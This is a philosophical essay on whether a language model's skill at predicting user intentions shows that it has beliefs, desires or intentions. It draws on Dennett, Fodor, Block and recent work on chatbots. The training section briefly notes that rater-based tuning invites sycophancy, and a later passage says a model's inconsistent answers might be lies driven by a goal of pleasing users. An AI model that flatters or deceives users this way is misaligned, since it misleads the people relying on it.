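# Does predicting what users want show that a language model has beliefs?

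## From predicting what a user wants to having beliefs about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. People who use them rarely write down everything they want, but the chatbots often fill in the rest correctly. When a person does this for someone else, they normally rely on beliefs about what the other person wants. For example, a waiter brings a second fork unasked because he believes that two diners mean to share a dessert. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has such beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the dispute to unstated assumptions about what meaning, representation and psychological attitudes are.

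Suppose a user leaves a bad meeting and tells an assistant that his manager is an idiot, that he is done, and that he wants a resignation letter right now. The assistant leaves out the insults and writes a short, courteous letter that gives notice, states his last working day, includes a line of thanks, and offers help with the handover. An onlooker would probably explain that the assistant kept the letter polite because the user will need a reference. The user never mentioned a reference, but he does need one, and he sends the letter unchanged the next morning.

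A user's intention here is whatever he is trying to achieve by sending a message, whether or not he states it. Developers want their models to work it out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, divides it into layers. The user's immediate desire is a letter, and his final goal is to leave this job without damaging his chances of the next one. He also has standards that he might not mention even if asked about his goals, such as a tone that an employer will accept. Askell and colleagues also want the model to respect a user's decisions about his own life, so if this user saw the polite draft and asked for the insults back, the model could object but should then normally put them in. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI likewise aims for models aligned with the needs of users and developers, and expects a model to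 fill in details that an instruction leaves open.

### Four claims about one letter

The onlooker's explanation runs together several claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. The letter fits the user's intention.
2. Some internal state of the model carries information about that intention and helps to produce the courteous wording.
3. The model believes that the user wants a courteous letter.
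4. The model itself intends to help the user get one.

Anyone can check whether the letter fits by reading it and asking the user, but it may fit for reasons that have little to do with this user. Most resignation letters are courteous, so a program that ignored everything in the message except the words "resignation letter" could have produced much the same text. Millière and Buckner borrow the distinction between performance and competence from cognitive science. They treat performance on a task as only defeasible evidence of competence, because a model's training data may have included similar items, or the model may rely on a superficial regularity that happens to go with the right answer.

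A second user helps to separate the possibilities. She is retiring, needs no reference, and wants her letter to record that she reported a broken safety guard three times and that nobody fixed it. If the assistant puts the same warm thanks in her letter, its success with the first user probably came from imitating the genre. If the tone fits the user's purpose across many such pairs, in wordings unlikely to appear in the training data, then something inside the model probably tracks what each user wants. Failures need the same careful interpretation, since a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

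Researchers have to look inside the model to show that an internal state carries the information and that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text) whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Then they remove that information and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. Researchers could test the letter the same way. They would look for an internal state that differs depending on whether the user wants to stay on good terms with an employer, alter it, and see whether the thanks disappear.

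Positive results on both tests would not be enough to show that a state represents the user's purpose, because a representation must be capable of being mistaken, and a mere link in a causal chain doesn't meet that condition. Millière and Buckner therefore hold that the state must also have the function of registering that purpose. Most theories of this kind determine a state's function from the history of selection or learning that produced it. The state can be called wrong for registering "wants to stay on good terms" for the retiring engineer only if it has this function.

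### What belief, desire and intention ordinarily do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Beliefs explain what people do only when combined with desires. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, she would stay on the sofa. Philosophers call this way of explaining and predicting behaviour intentional psychology or folk psychology.

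Many philosophers identify belief by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four that recur in the literature. Beliefs arise from perception and by inference from other beliefs. Someone who believes an action would bring about a result, wants that result, and has no stronger desire against it will typically form an intention to act. People also usually assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity.

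One polite letter is weak evidence of belief by the standards of that list. If the assistant believed that the user wanted to part on good terms, the belief should also affect its responses when he asks for a farewell note to his colleagues, or asks whether to copy in the head of personnel. The assistant should also report the belief if someone asks what the user wants, and give up the belief if he explains that he is emigrating and will never need a reference. The belief doesn't determine the tone of the letter by itself, because an assistant that believed the same thing about the user but wanted to embarrass him would write something rude. Some philosophers make this independence from any single response part of their account of belief, and call it decoupled representation.

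Philosophers also say that belief "aims at truth", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* traces to Bernard Williams. One common explanation is that a belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, but a desire isn't. This doesn't require believers to always seek the truth. If the user secretly wanted the insults left in, a belief that he wanted a courteous letter would be mistaken, while a desire for him to send one would only be unsatisfied.

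The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, in a passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Because each definition depends on the other, a system with no desires has no beliefs on this account, however much information about users it carries. To have beliefs, it would need some desires, but not necessarily a desire to help.

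An intention also involves commitment. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which a person fills in over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he thinks even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because someone can want above all to resign and still not have settled on doing it. Once he has settled on it, he tends not to reconsider without reason. He looks for the means to do it and avoids plans that conflict with it. Bratman thinks rationality requires this kind of consistency, though other philosophers dispute how strict the requirement is.

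For the assistant, intending to help the user get a courteous letter would involve asking for his leaving date because the letter needs one, and keeping to the aim through several rounds of revision, even when he loses his temper again. This intention differs from the user's own, which the assistant only has to detect. A con artist, for example, can detect what his victim wants while intending something else.

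### Two kinds of successful prediction

"Prediction" can mean two different things here. The assistant predicts the user when it infers from his angry message that he will be glad of a polite letter. An observer predicts the assistant when she assumes that it wants to help the user and believes he wants to stay on good terms, and so expects the farewell note it writes for him to leave out the manager's failings too.

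The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the observer's method the intentional stance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with two other methods, which use physics and function. We can predict a diver's path to the water if we know physics, and we can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill if we know what hearts are for. To predict that Heddy will board up her windows, it helps to suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett holds that having beliefs is just behaving in patterns that the intentional stance captures well and the other two methods capture badly. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have beliefs. His position is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough.

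Predicting what a user wants and being usefully treated as having beliefs and desires can each occur without the other. An online shop's recommendation system can predict what a customer will want from a table of what earlier customers bought together, and anyone who has the table can predict the recommendation without attributing beliefs to the system. A chess program that assumes its opponent will always make the best reply has no information about what that particular opponent wants, but the opponent may still do well to treat the program as wanting to protect its queen.

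A high score at guessing what users want is primarily evidence that a model's outputs fit what users want. The argument from predictive success to real beliefs starts from an observer's success at predicting the model by attributing beliefs to it, which needs separate evidence. Those predictions also need to be compared with predictions from simpler rules. If the rule "resignation letters come out polite" predicts a polite letter as well as the assistant's supposed beliefs do, the observer has gained nothing by attributing those beliefs.

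### What training rewards

Developers train a chatbot's model in two main phases, the first of which is pretraining. The model receives the opening of an existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, so that the model gives the actual next token a slightly higher probability. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, taken from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the model should learn to favour "way" after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so if given the angry message, it might just continue the rant.

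The second phase, posttraining, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on chosen examples of requests and good responses. Then people or other AI systems rate or rank answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. They often use a reward model, a second model trained to score answers by how much human raters would prefer them. If raters saw a courteous resignation letter, a vicious one and a lecture on anger, most would presumably choose the courteous letter, and the adjustment would make similar answers more likely. Over many requests, this strengthens whatever in the model's processing tends to give users what they want.

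Raters score only the answers, though, so a polite business letter gets the same rating whether the model wrote it because of a belief about the user or because it makes all business letters polite. Ratings also measure what raters like, which is one reason to expect some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true.

None of this counts against beliefs either. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else. The inference overlooks posttraining, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, such as a physics textbook. In work that Millière and Buckner report, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that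 tuning on human preferences can select internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, and so give those states the function of representing the world. A similar argument can be made about representing users. A model that kept track of each person's purpose would do better with the retiring engineer than one with a fixed habit of politeness, and if the training data contain enough people like her, the ratings will favour it. How often the ratings do so is an empirical question that knowing the training method does not settle.

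### What hangs on the answer

To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false. Suppose the assistant tells the user that his manager will take the letter well. If the assistant has no beliefs, the sentence may still be false and mislead him, but it is a lie only in a figurative sense. Goldstein and Levinstein show how much our interpretation of a model's behavior can depend on whether it has beliefs. Language models often give different answers when someone rewords a question. They may do so because they have no stable beliefs. Alternatively, a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and give some answers that depart from what it believes, in which case the inconsistency is evidence of lying.

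Talk of caring raises the same difficulty. Askell and colleagues want Claude's helpfulness to flow from "deep and genuine care" for users. They say they use human terms partly because they expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts and partly because some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. Their wording is evidence of Anthropic's aims. Whether a model cares about the man with the resignation letter, beyond writing what a caring person would write, depends on whether it has attitudes towards him at all.

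Desire also matters because, on one influential account that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, a being can be harmed because it has desires that can go unsatisfied, although they allow that moral status may also require consciousness. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude has "some kind of consciousness or moral status". On the desire account, carrying information about what a user wants would not be enough to make a model capable of being harmed, since those desires are the user's. Pursuing a goal might not be enough either. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, whose work Millière and Buckner survey, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that serve a goal over several steps. To have desires, he argues, the system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents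 built on language models get their goals from their designers, so on his view they can be agents without having desires in the fuller sense.

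## The argument from predictive success to real beliefs

The user hands in his letter, which gives 30 June as his last working day. His manager knows nothing about his brain, but she assumes that he wants to leave and that he believes he has given proper notice. She therefore books the handover for the final week of June and doesn't expect to see him on 1 July, and she will almost certainly be right. Similarly, Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that anyone can predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but nobody could work it out by tracing the photons from the brick to his eye and the neurotransmitters from his optic nerve to his motor nerves.

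Some philosophers take this success as evidence that people really have beliefs. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People predict one another's behaviour well by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. The best explanation of this success is that intentional psychology is roughly true of the people it describes.
3. If it is roughly true of them, they have beliefs.
4. So people have beliefs.

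We often explain success by accuracy, as in the second premise. In Dennett's example, a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart accurately shows where the rocks are. Perhaps people who attribute beliefs also do well because their attributions are accurate.

Almost nobody in this debate rejects the first premise. Even Paul Churchland, who thinks there are no beliefs, calls folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" in a passage that Dennett quotes. Astrology also offers elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett points out that people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. The participants disagree about why folk psychology works and what follows from that.

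### Fodor's version

Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987), the best-known defence of the argument, concludes much more than that people have beliefs. According to *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015), Fodor holds that beliefs and desires have content and cause behaviour because of that content. Content can affect behaviour, on this account, because a belief is something like a sentence in the brain, its form reflects its meaning, and the brain's machinery responds to the form. The user clears his desk on 30 June because a sentence of this kind in his brain means "my last day is 30 June" and its form helps cause him to do it.

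Dennett imagines an instrument that would confirm this, a "syntactoscope" that reads the formulae in someone's brain. If Fodor is right, it should pick out the same beliefs that we attribute to people in daily life, but more sharply. When people don't act as we predict, Fodor can explain it by slips, poor observation and other interference with an orderly inner process.

Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), breaks the position into three clauses and calls it the simple coordination thesis. Stich (2004), in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, quotes them in full. In paraphrase they are:

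- (a) The concepts we use to interpret each other make up something like a theory of how the human mind is organised inside, and of how that organisation tracks the world outside.
- (b) Our skill at interpreting people depends on this theory and on our ability to apply it when we need it.
- (c) We often explain or anticipate behaviour successfully because the theory is largely true.

Clause (c) is close to the second premise of the argument, and it depends on the other two. If (a) is false, folk psychology doesn't describe anything inside people's heads, so its success can't confirm that such a description is correct. If (b) is false, people make their good predictions by some other means, so those predictions aren't evidence for the theory.

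Fodor also had to answer doubts about the theory that have nothing to do with how well it predicts. *Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, a critical notice of the book, lists three. First, two people with identical brains might believe different things because their surroundings differ, which would make it hard to see how the content of a belief could explain what a brain does. Second, the content of each belief might depend on all the person's other beliefs, in which case hardly any two people would ever believe the same thing. Third, meaning might have no place in natural science. In a passage that Stich quotes, Fodor says he thinks this last worry is the deepest motive for denying that beliefs exist. According to the notice, the burden is on critics to show that no respectable science could include states of the kind Fodor describes.

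### A useful theory can be false

Churchland and other eliminativists accept that folk psychology predicts well but deny that beliefs exist. Stich and Ravenscroft, in *What is folk psychology?*, summarise their argument that beliefs are things posited by a folk theory of the mind, that the theory is radically false, and that there are therefore no beliefs. Churchland compares beliefs with witches and with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The phlogiston theory explained why a candle goes out under a glass jar (the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold), but there is no phlogiston.

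Many false theories are useful, but this gives the eliminativist little support. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most calculations although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists treat buyers and sellers as perfectly rational. Yet Newton's mechanics is nearly right at everyday speeds, and nobody concludes from its errors that planets have no mass. The eliminativist has to show that folk psychology is more like the phlogiston theory than like Newton's mechanics, and explain its predictive success some other way.

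Churchland has part of such an explanation. He describes a person's statement as a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional "solid" that is part of the real state of the speaker's brain. A shadow is also a projection, and someone good at reading shadows can predict a lot about the object that casts them, even though the object isn't flat. Similarly, sentences about what the user believes could be a good guide to his behaviour even if nothing in his brain is divided up the way the sentences are.

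Churchland expects neuroscience to find a description so much better that people will drop folk psychology, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett thinks this is only a hunch. A description at the level of neurons would predict more but would be too laborious for almost anyone to use, and he offers to bet against a rival that is better overall. His argument is a good reason to expect people to keep talking about beliefs, but not yet a reason to think beliefs exist, because a false theory can also be easy to use.

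Folk psychology might also be moderately wrong. Sterelny suspects that several different relations in nature, rather than a single one, make inner states "about" something. He argues that folk psychology could survive this, as folk biology would survive if plant species turned out to be a different sort of thing from animal species. Stich asks whether this means that ordinary people have made a serious but not catastrophic mistake, and complains that Sterelny never says what the mistake is. If people can make a mistake of that size, they could have beliefs while being wrong about much of what a belief is.

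Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks ordinary people's idea of belief involves so little that even the most radical developments in cognitive science would not overturn it. That makes beliefs much safer from the eliminativist. But the less folk psychology implies about the inside of the head, the less we can infer from its success about what is there. Someone who accepts the success argument on Egan's terms can therefore conclude that beliefs exist, but not that they are Fodor's inner sentences.

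### Predicting without a true theory

Clause (b) is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes "theory-theory", the view that people interpret each other by using a theory, as mainstream among analytic philosophers. But Sterelny suspects that much of our success comes from other adaptations for interpreting people. He doesn't reject the success argument, but thinks its supporters overstate its power.

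An alternative explanation is simulation. Simulationists think that we predict others by running our own reasoning on their situation. The manager would imagine having resigned, notice that she wouldn't come in on 1 July, and expect the same of the user. Her prediction would be accurate because the two of them reason alike, whether or not she has a true theory of reasoning. Stich replies to Sterelny that even if much of our success could come about without a largely true theory, only one argument for the theory would fail. People could still have a correct theory and use it. Simulation would also be a problem for eliminativists, because they claim that our folk theory is false, which requires us to have one.

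Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, goes further and asks whether folk psychology makes any claims that could be true or false. He compares it to model-building in science. Biologists who study natural selection often describe an imaginary population with a few genotypes, specify how well each one survives and how the members mate, work out what happens over the generations, and compare the result with a real population. One biologist may use such a model only to make predictions, while another takes it as an accurate description of how the real population works. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, they have different construals of the same model, and nothing in the model determines which construal is correct.

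Godfrey-Smith suggests that people treat each other in a similar way. They put together a profile of beliefs, hopes and fears, and work out what an agent with that profile would do. They can use the same model under different construals. A driver on the freeway who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left needs only a prediction, while a court that asks whether a defendant feared for his life when he fired the fatal shot wants to know what went on inside him. Godfrey-Smith answers "Nothing" to the question of what folk psychology itself is committed to.

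If he is right, the second premise is too hasty. The driver's success supports the construal the driver relies on, that the other man behaves like the imaginary agent. The court's construal needs separate evidence. Godfrey-Smith reports Daniel Stoljar's objection that people can use a sentence for many purposes while it keeps one definite meaning. He concedes the point and defends his view as one option among several. He supports it with an episode from a 2003 conference, where philosophers were discussing very demanding conditions on having beliefs. Frank Jackson remarked that he thought it obvious that some animals have beliefs. As Godfrey-Smith remembers it, most of the audience switched to another way of understanding the word "belief" more than they agreed or disagreed.

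*Folk Psychology as a Model* claims in its abstract to dissolve the debate about eliminativism. It may well dissolve the part about what folk psychology as such implies about the mind. But cognitive science still has to determine whether anything inside people resembles the profiles we make for them.

### Belief as a pattern

Dennett accepts that people have beliefs but not Fodor's explanation of why attributing them works. He starts with a rectangle of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the rows form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots break the pattern, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits, but if half the dots are random, the list uses up the whole saving. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter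 than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

He then turns to John Horton Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. This rule fixes everything that happens, so anyone with enough patience can predict the grid perfectly. Yet one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of these cells. One estimate that Dennett cites puts a self-reproducing version at about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide at a millimetre per cell. Such a machine could play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

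The observer may sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or debris may drift in and break it. But she saves an enormous amount of work, and she can do so only because the grid has an order she can use. Dennett says the same of people. In his view, when we talk about beliefs, we indirectly measure the very complicated dispositions of brain and body, and beliefs are real enough to deserve the name as long as we can measure those dispositions this well.

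Fodor would ask where the order in people's behavior comes from if no sentences in the brain produce it. Dennett answers that selection can produce order that isn't written down anywhere. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though no part of the bird contains a statement of them. Evolution and learning could likewise have made people behave much as a rational agent with certain beliefs would, through many small mechanisms that don't correspond one-to-one with those beliefs.

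On Dennett's view, two patterns might be equally good at predicting a person, with no further fact about which one holds her beliefs. Many people will find this hard to accept. Suppose that Brown and Jones each have a scheme of beliefs and desires for a woman called Ella. Both schemes predict her well over the years, and both sometimes miss. Brown's scheme predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones's predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett thinks Brown has not necessarily found her real beliefs, because Jones can treat the case as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly expected her to order the lobster. Anyone who thinks there must be a further fact about what Ella believes wants something behind the pattern, and will probably prefer representationalism.

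### A machine with stored answers

If fitting a pattern of behaviour were enough to have a mind, the mechanism behind the behaviour wouldn't matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block invented a machine to show that the mechanism does matter. He was responding to the proposal that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of remarks. Philosophers had already shown that simpler behavioural definitions of single attitudes fail. For example, wanting an ice cream can't be just a disposition to take it, because a man who wants one will take it only if he knows what it is and has no stronger wish to avoid owing someone a favour. But philosophers had not ruled out the idea that a general capacity to talk sensibly is enough for thought.

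Two people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team that writes down every one in which the second party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the whole list. If the user types that his manager is an idiot and he wants a resignation letter, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that message, picks one at random and prints its second line. When he replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them. It can respond sensibly for the full hour whatever he types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

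Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we stop admiring his chess when we learn how he does it. Block concludes that two systems could have exactly the same capacities for behaviour but differ in whether they think, because they process information differently. He allows that Martians with quite different mechanisms could be as intelligent as we are, so long as their processing has some minimum richness, though he admits he can't say much about what that richness is.

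The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself estimates that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block answers that he needs only a logical possibility, because his opponents were saying what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. He also thinks that smaller versions might be possible. The programmers could limit the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, store the answers as a branching tree so that shared openings appear only once, and add some tricks. The answers needn't be perfect, since people misread things, ramble and get bored. The tricks can work surprisingly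 well. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

I think both sides are partly right, because the table refutes a definition of thought in terms of behaviour, but its impossible size means behaviour can still be good evidence of thought.

 

A real machine that copes with an hour of unrestricted conversation can't be using a complete table, so it must be using some other method. Weizenbaum's program shows that this method may be very crude if the questions are easy to anticipate.

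Block reports that Dennett pressed a related objection at a conference in 1978. Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an explosion in the amount of searching required. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds it unclear, since some version of the table may qualify if the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings may not qualify if it has to avoid the explosion altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

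Interpretationists about belief face the same choice, because a table of Aunt Bertha's answers fits the pattern of her beliefs for an hour as well as she does. They can accept that the table believes what she believes, or add a requirement about its inner workings, which brings them closer to representationalism.

### When the system does the predicting

According to the success argument, the manager's successful predictions of the user show that the user has beliefs, but they give no reason to think that the manager has any. This is easy to miss when two people predict each other, because we already assume that both have beliefs.

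The same is true when the assistant predicts that the user will appreciate a polite letter. If the argument were applied to the assistant, its first premise would be about how well other people predict the assistant, so the assistant's own skill at prediction doesn't establish that premise.

Clause (b) of the simple coordination thesis is the claim that human skill at interpreting people depends on a theory of how they work. This is controversial, and even if it is true, it doesn't follow that anything else with the skill must have the theory and the beliefs that presumably come with it. Block's programmers could write a second table that lists, for every message a user could type in an hour, what he most likely wants. The table would guess very well without any theory of people, because the programmers did all the interpreting in advance.

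An interpretationist therefore also needs the premise that the best way to predict the system's own behavior is to suppose that it has beliefs about what the user wants. The retiring engineer, for example, wants her letter to record the broken safety guard. If an observer supposes that the assistant believes she wants her complaint on record, and that it wants to help her, the observer can predict that it will leave out the warm thanks, keep the dates of her three reports when she asks for a shorter draft, and suggest that she save a copy. The simple rule that resignation letters come out polite would predict none of this. If all of it happens, one attribution has replaced a long list of separate facts, which is the sort of simplification Dennett looks for.

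A representationalist needs a different premise, namely that the best explanation of the system's success is an internal state that has the right content and plays the role of a belief in producing behaviour. The rival explanations are stored answers, imitation of genre conventions, and superficial cues that happen to correlate with what users want. Ruling these out is not quite enough, because a state could carry the right information and still affect only one kind of response. Representationalists disagree about how much more the state must do to count as a belief.

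A system can satisfy one premise without satisfying the other. The programmers' table might satisfy the interpretationist's premise for an hour, but it would not satisfy the representationalist's. Block notes that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently if it believed that doing so was against its interests. Similarly, an assistant could have a belief about what the engineer wants and ignore it when writing her letter. It would do badly on a test of guessing what users want, but a representationalist could still say that it has the belief.

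## Philosophers' positions on belief and intention in language models

Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence from actual language models is enough for interpretationists or representationalists to credit them with beliefs. A few think we can show that the models have beliefs without first choosing between the two theories.

### Belief as the most usable explanation

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. They judge an explanation of behaviour by its accuracy, the range of situations it covers, and how easily people can draw predictions from it. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use but covers almost nothing, since nobody can tell when an apple has this desire except by watching it fall. Atomic physics covers everything a person does, but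 nobody can use it to work out whether a friend will want a coffee. Explaining the friend's behaviour by her beliefs and desires does well enough on all three criteria, and interpretationists hold that this is sufficient for her to have those beliefs and desires.

Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and then asks what Lu is like. The model might reply that Lu does research, teaches, holds office hours and reads French. A full account of its weights and training would explain this reply, but no one could use that account to predict it. We can predict most of it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. Attributing beliefs to the model can help us predict its answers even when it makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted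 itself every time we asked more about Lu, attributing beliefs about Lu to it would help us predict very little. By interpretationist standards, a model that did this on every subject would have no beliefs.

If the assistant believes that the user with the resignation letter needs to stay on good terms with his employer, we would expect it to advise him to keep his exit interview short and not to complain about his manager online. However, the rule that assistants give cautious advice about work predicts the same advice. Lederman and Mahowald mainly compare beliefs with explanations of a model's inner workings, which they expect to remain about as hard to use as neuroscience. Rules of thumb about genres are much easier to use, so they are a more serious alternative to beliefs. The belief and the rule lead to different predictions about the retiring engineer, and only a range of cases like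 hers could show that the belief explains more than the rule.

Lederman and Mahowald grant that models sometimes get the right answer by picking up accidental patterns in their training data. They treat these cases like shivering or slips of the tongue, which we explain biologically without doubting that people have beliefs. The comparison is reasonable if such cases are exceptions, but not if they make up most of what a model does.

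An interpretationist also has to attribute desires, because beliefs alone don't predict behaviour. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to this problem in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). The courteous letter fits several desires equally well, including a desire to help the user and a desire for his approval. If he asks for the insults back, an assistant that wants approval will just restore them, while one that wants to help will first warn him that he may need a reference. But an assistant that restores them without a warning may also want to help, if it believes he already has another job. The observer therefore has to watch the assistant in many situations, and can only narrow down its beliefs and desires if it behaves fairly consistently across them.

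### Names that nobody had used before

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view "bibliotechnism", according to which a model's words have only borrowed meaning. If a photocopier accidentally copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the page's author used it to refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald think borrowed meaning can account for most of what models write, even when the sentences are new. The individual words get their meanings from human writers, and the sentences make sense because the model learned from text that made sense.

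They think newly invented names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, no one in its training data had ever called him that. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have named those parts before, because they didn't exist. On a standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending it to refer to something. If models have intentions, the same theory explains how they introduce names.

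A defender of bibliotechnism could look for the intention in some human being instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The raters who helped to train the model.** They expect that models without this training could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to meaning.
- **The developers.** Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful names.
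- **The user who wrote the prompt.** The name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising answer, but it may allow too much. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

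They don't claim to have ruled out the last answer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, subtitled *Design Intention and Derivative Reference in Large Language Models*, defends a version of the second answer. It accepts that a model's names have no link to human chains of communication, but argues that the model's outputs can still be meaningful and true.

Suppose the assistant also helps the user with his handover notes. He mentions that two deliveries always arrive at once on Thursdays, and the assistant calls this "the Thursday tangle" and reuses the label in a checklist. Either the assistant meant the label to refer to the clash, or the user gave it that meaning when he read it. The second explanation seems natural here, because he will use the checklist. A defender of bibliotechnism can also deny that such labels refer to anything until a person adopts them. Lederman and Mahowald have some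 sympathy with this response, and they conclude only that new names are some evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions. Even if the assistant did intend to name the clash, that would be very little evidence that it believes anything about what the user wants.

### Starting from what anyone can observe

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use much simpler evidence to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent on a par with human beings. They begin with the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, for example by saying that the capital of France is Paris. They argue that something that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They also argue that answering a question is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that whatever has intentions has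 goals.

If the user asks the assistant what he is trying to achieve with his letter, it may reply that he wants to leave without hurting his chances of getting a reference. If the assistant reliably answers such questions correctly, it knows what he wants, and therefore believes that he wants it. By the same reasoning, the assistant intended to write the letter, because writing it was something the assistant did.

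Cappelen and Dever defend each step as a reasonable inference that strong evidence could overturn, without relying on a theory of what belief is. They say we learn about other people's minds in the same way, without examining their brains. They also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is to infer that a model is *just* a text predictor because it is a text predictor. Michael Jordan, for example, is a basketball player, but he isn't just a basketball player. The second is to treat poor performance as proof that a model has no mind. Children also make things up, ignore questions and wander off mid-conversation, but we don't conclude that they have no thoughts.

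The opening observation is the argument's weak point. Someone who doubts that the assistant has beliefs will also doubt that it answers questions in any sense that requires knowledge. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that ordinary language allows a weaker sense. We say that a medical test or a database search "found" something without attributing a mind to it. Block's machine with its table of stored conversations would also correctly name the capital of France. Cappelen and Dever argue at length that talk of ChatGPT understanding questions is neither loose talk nor pretence, but the fact that people talk this way is not enough to establish that.

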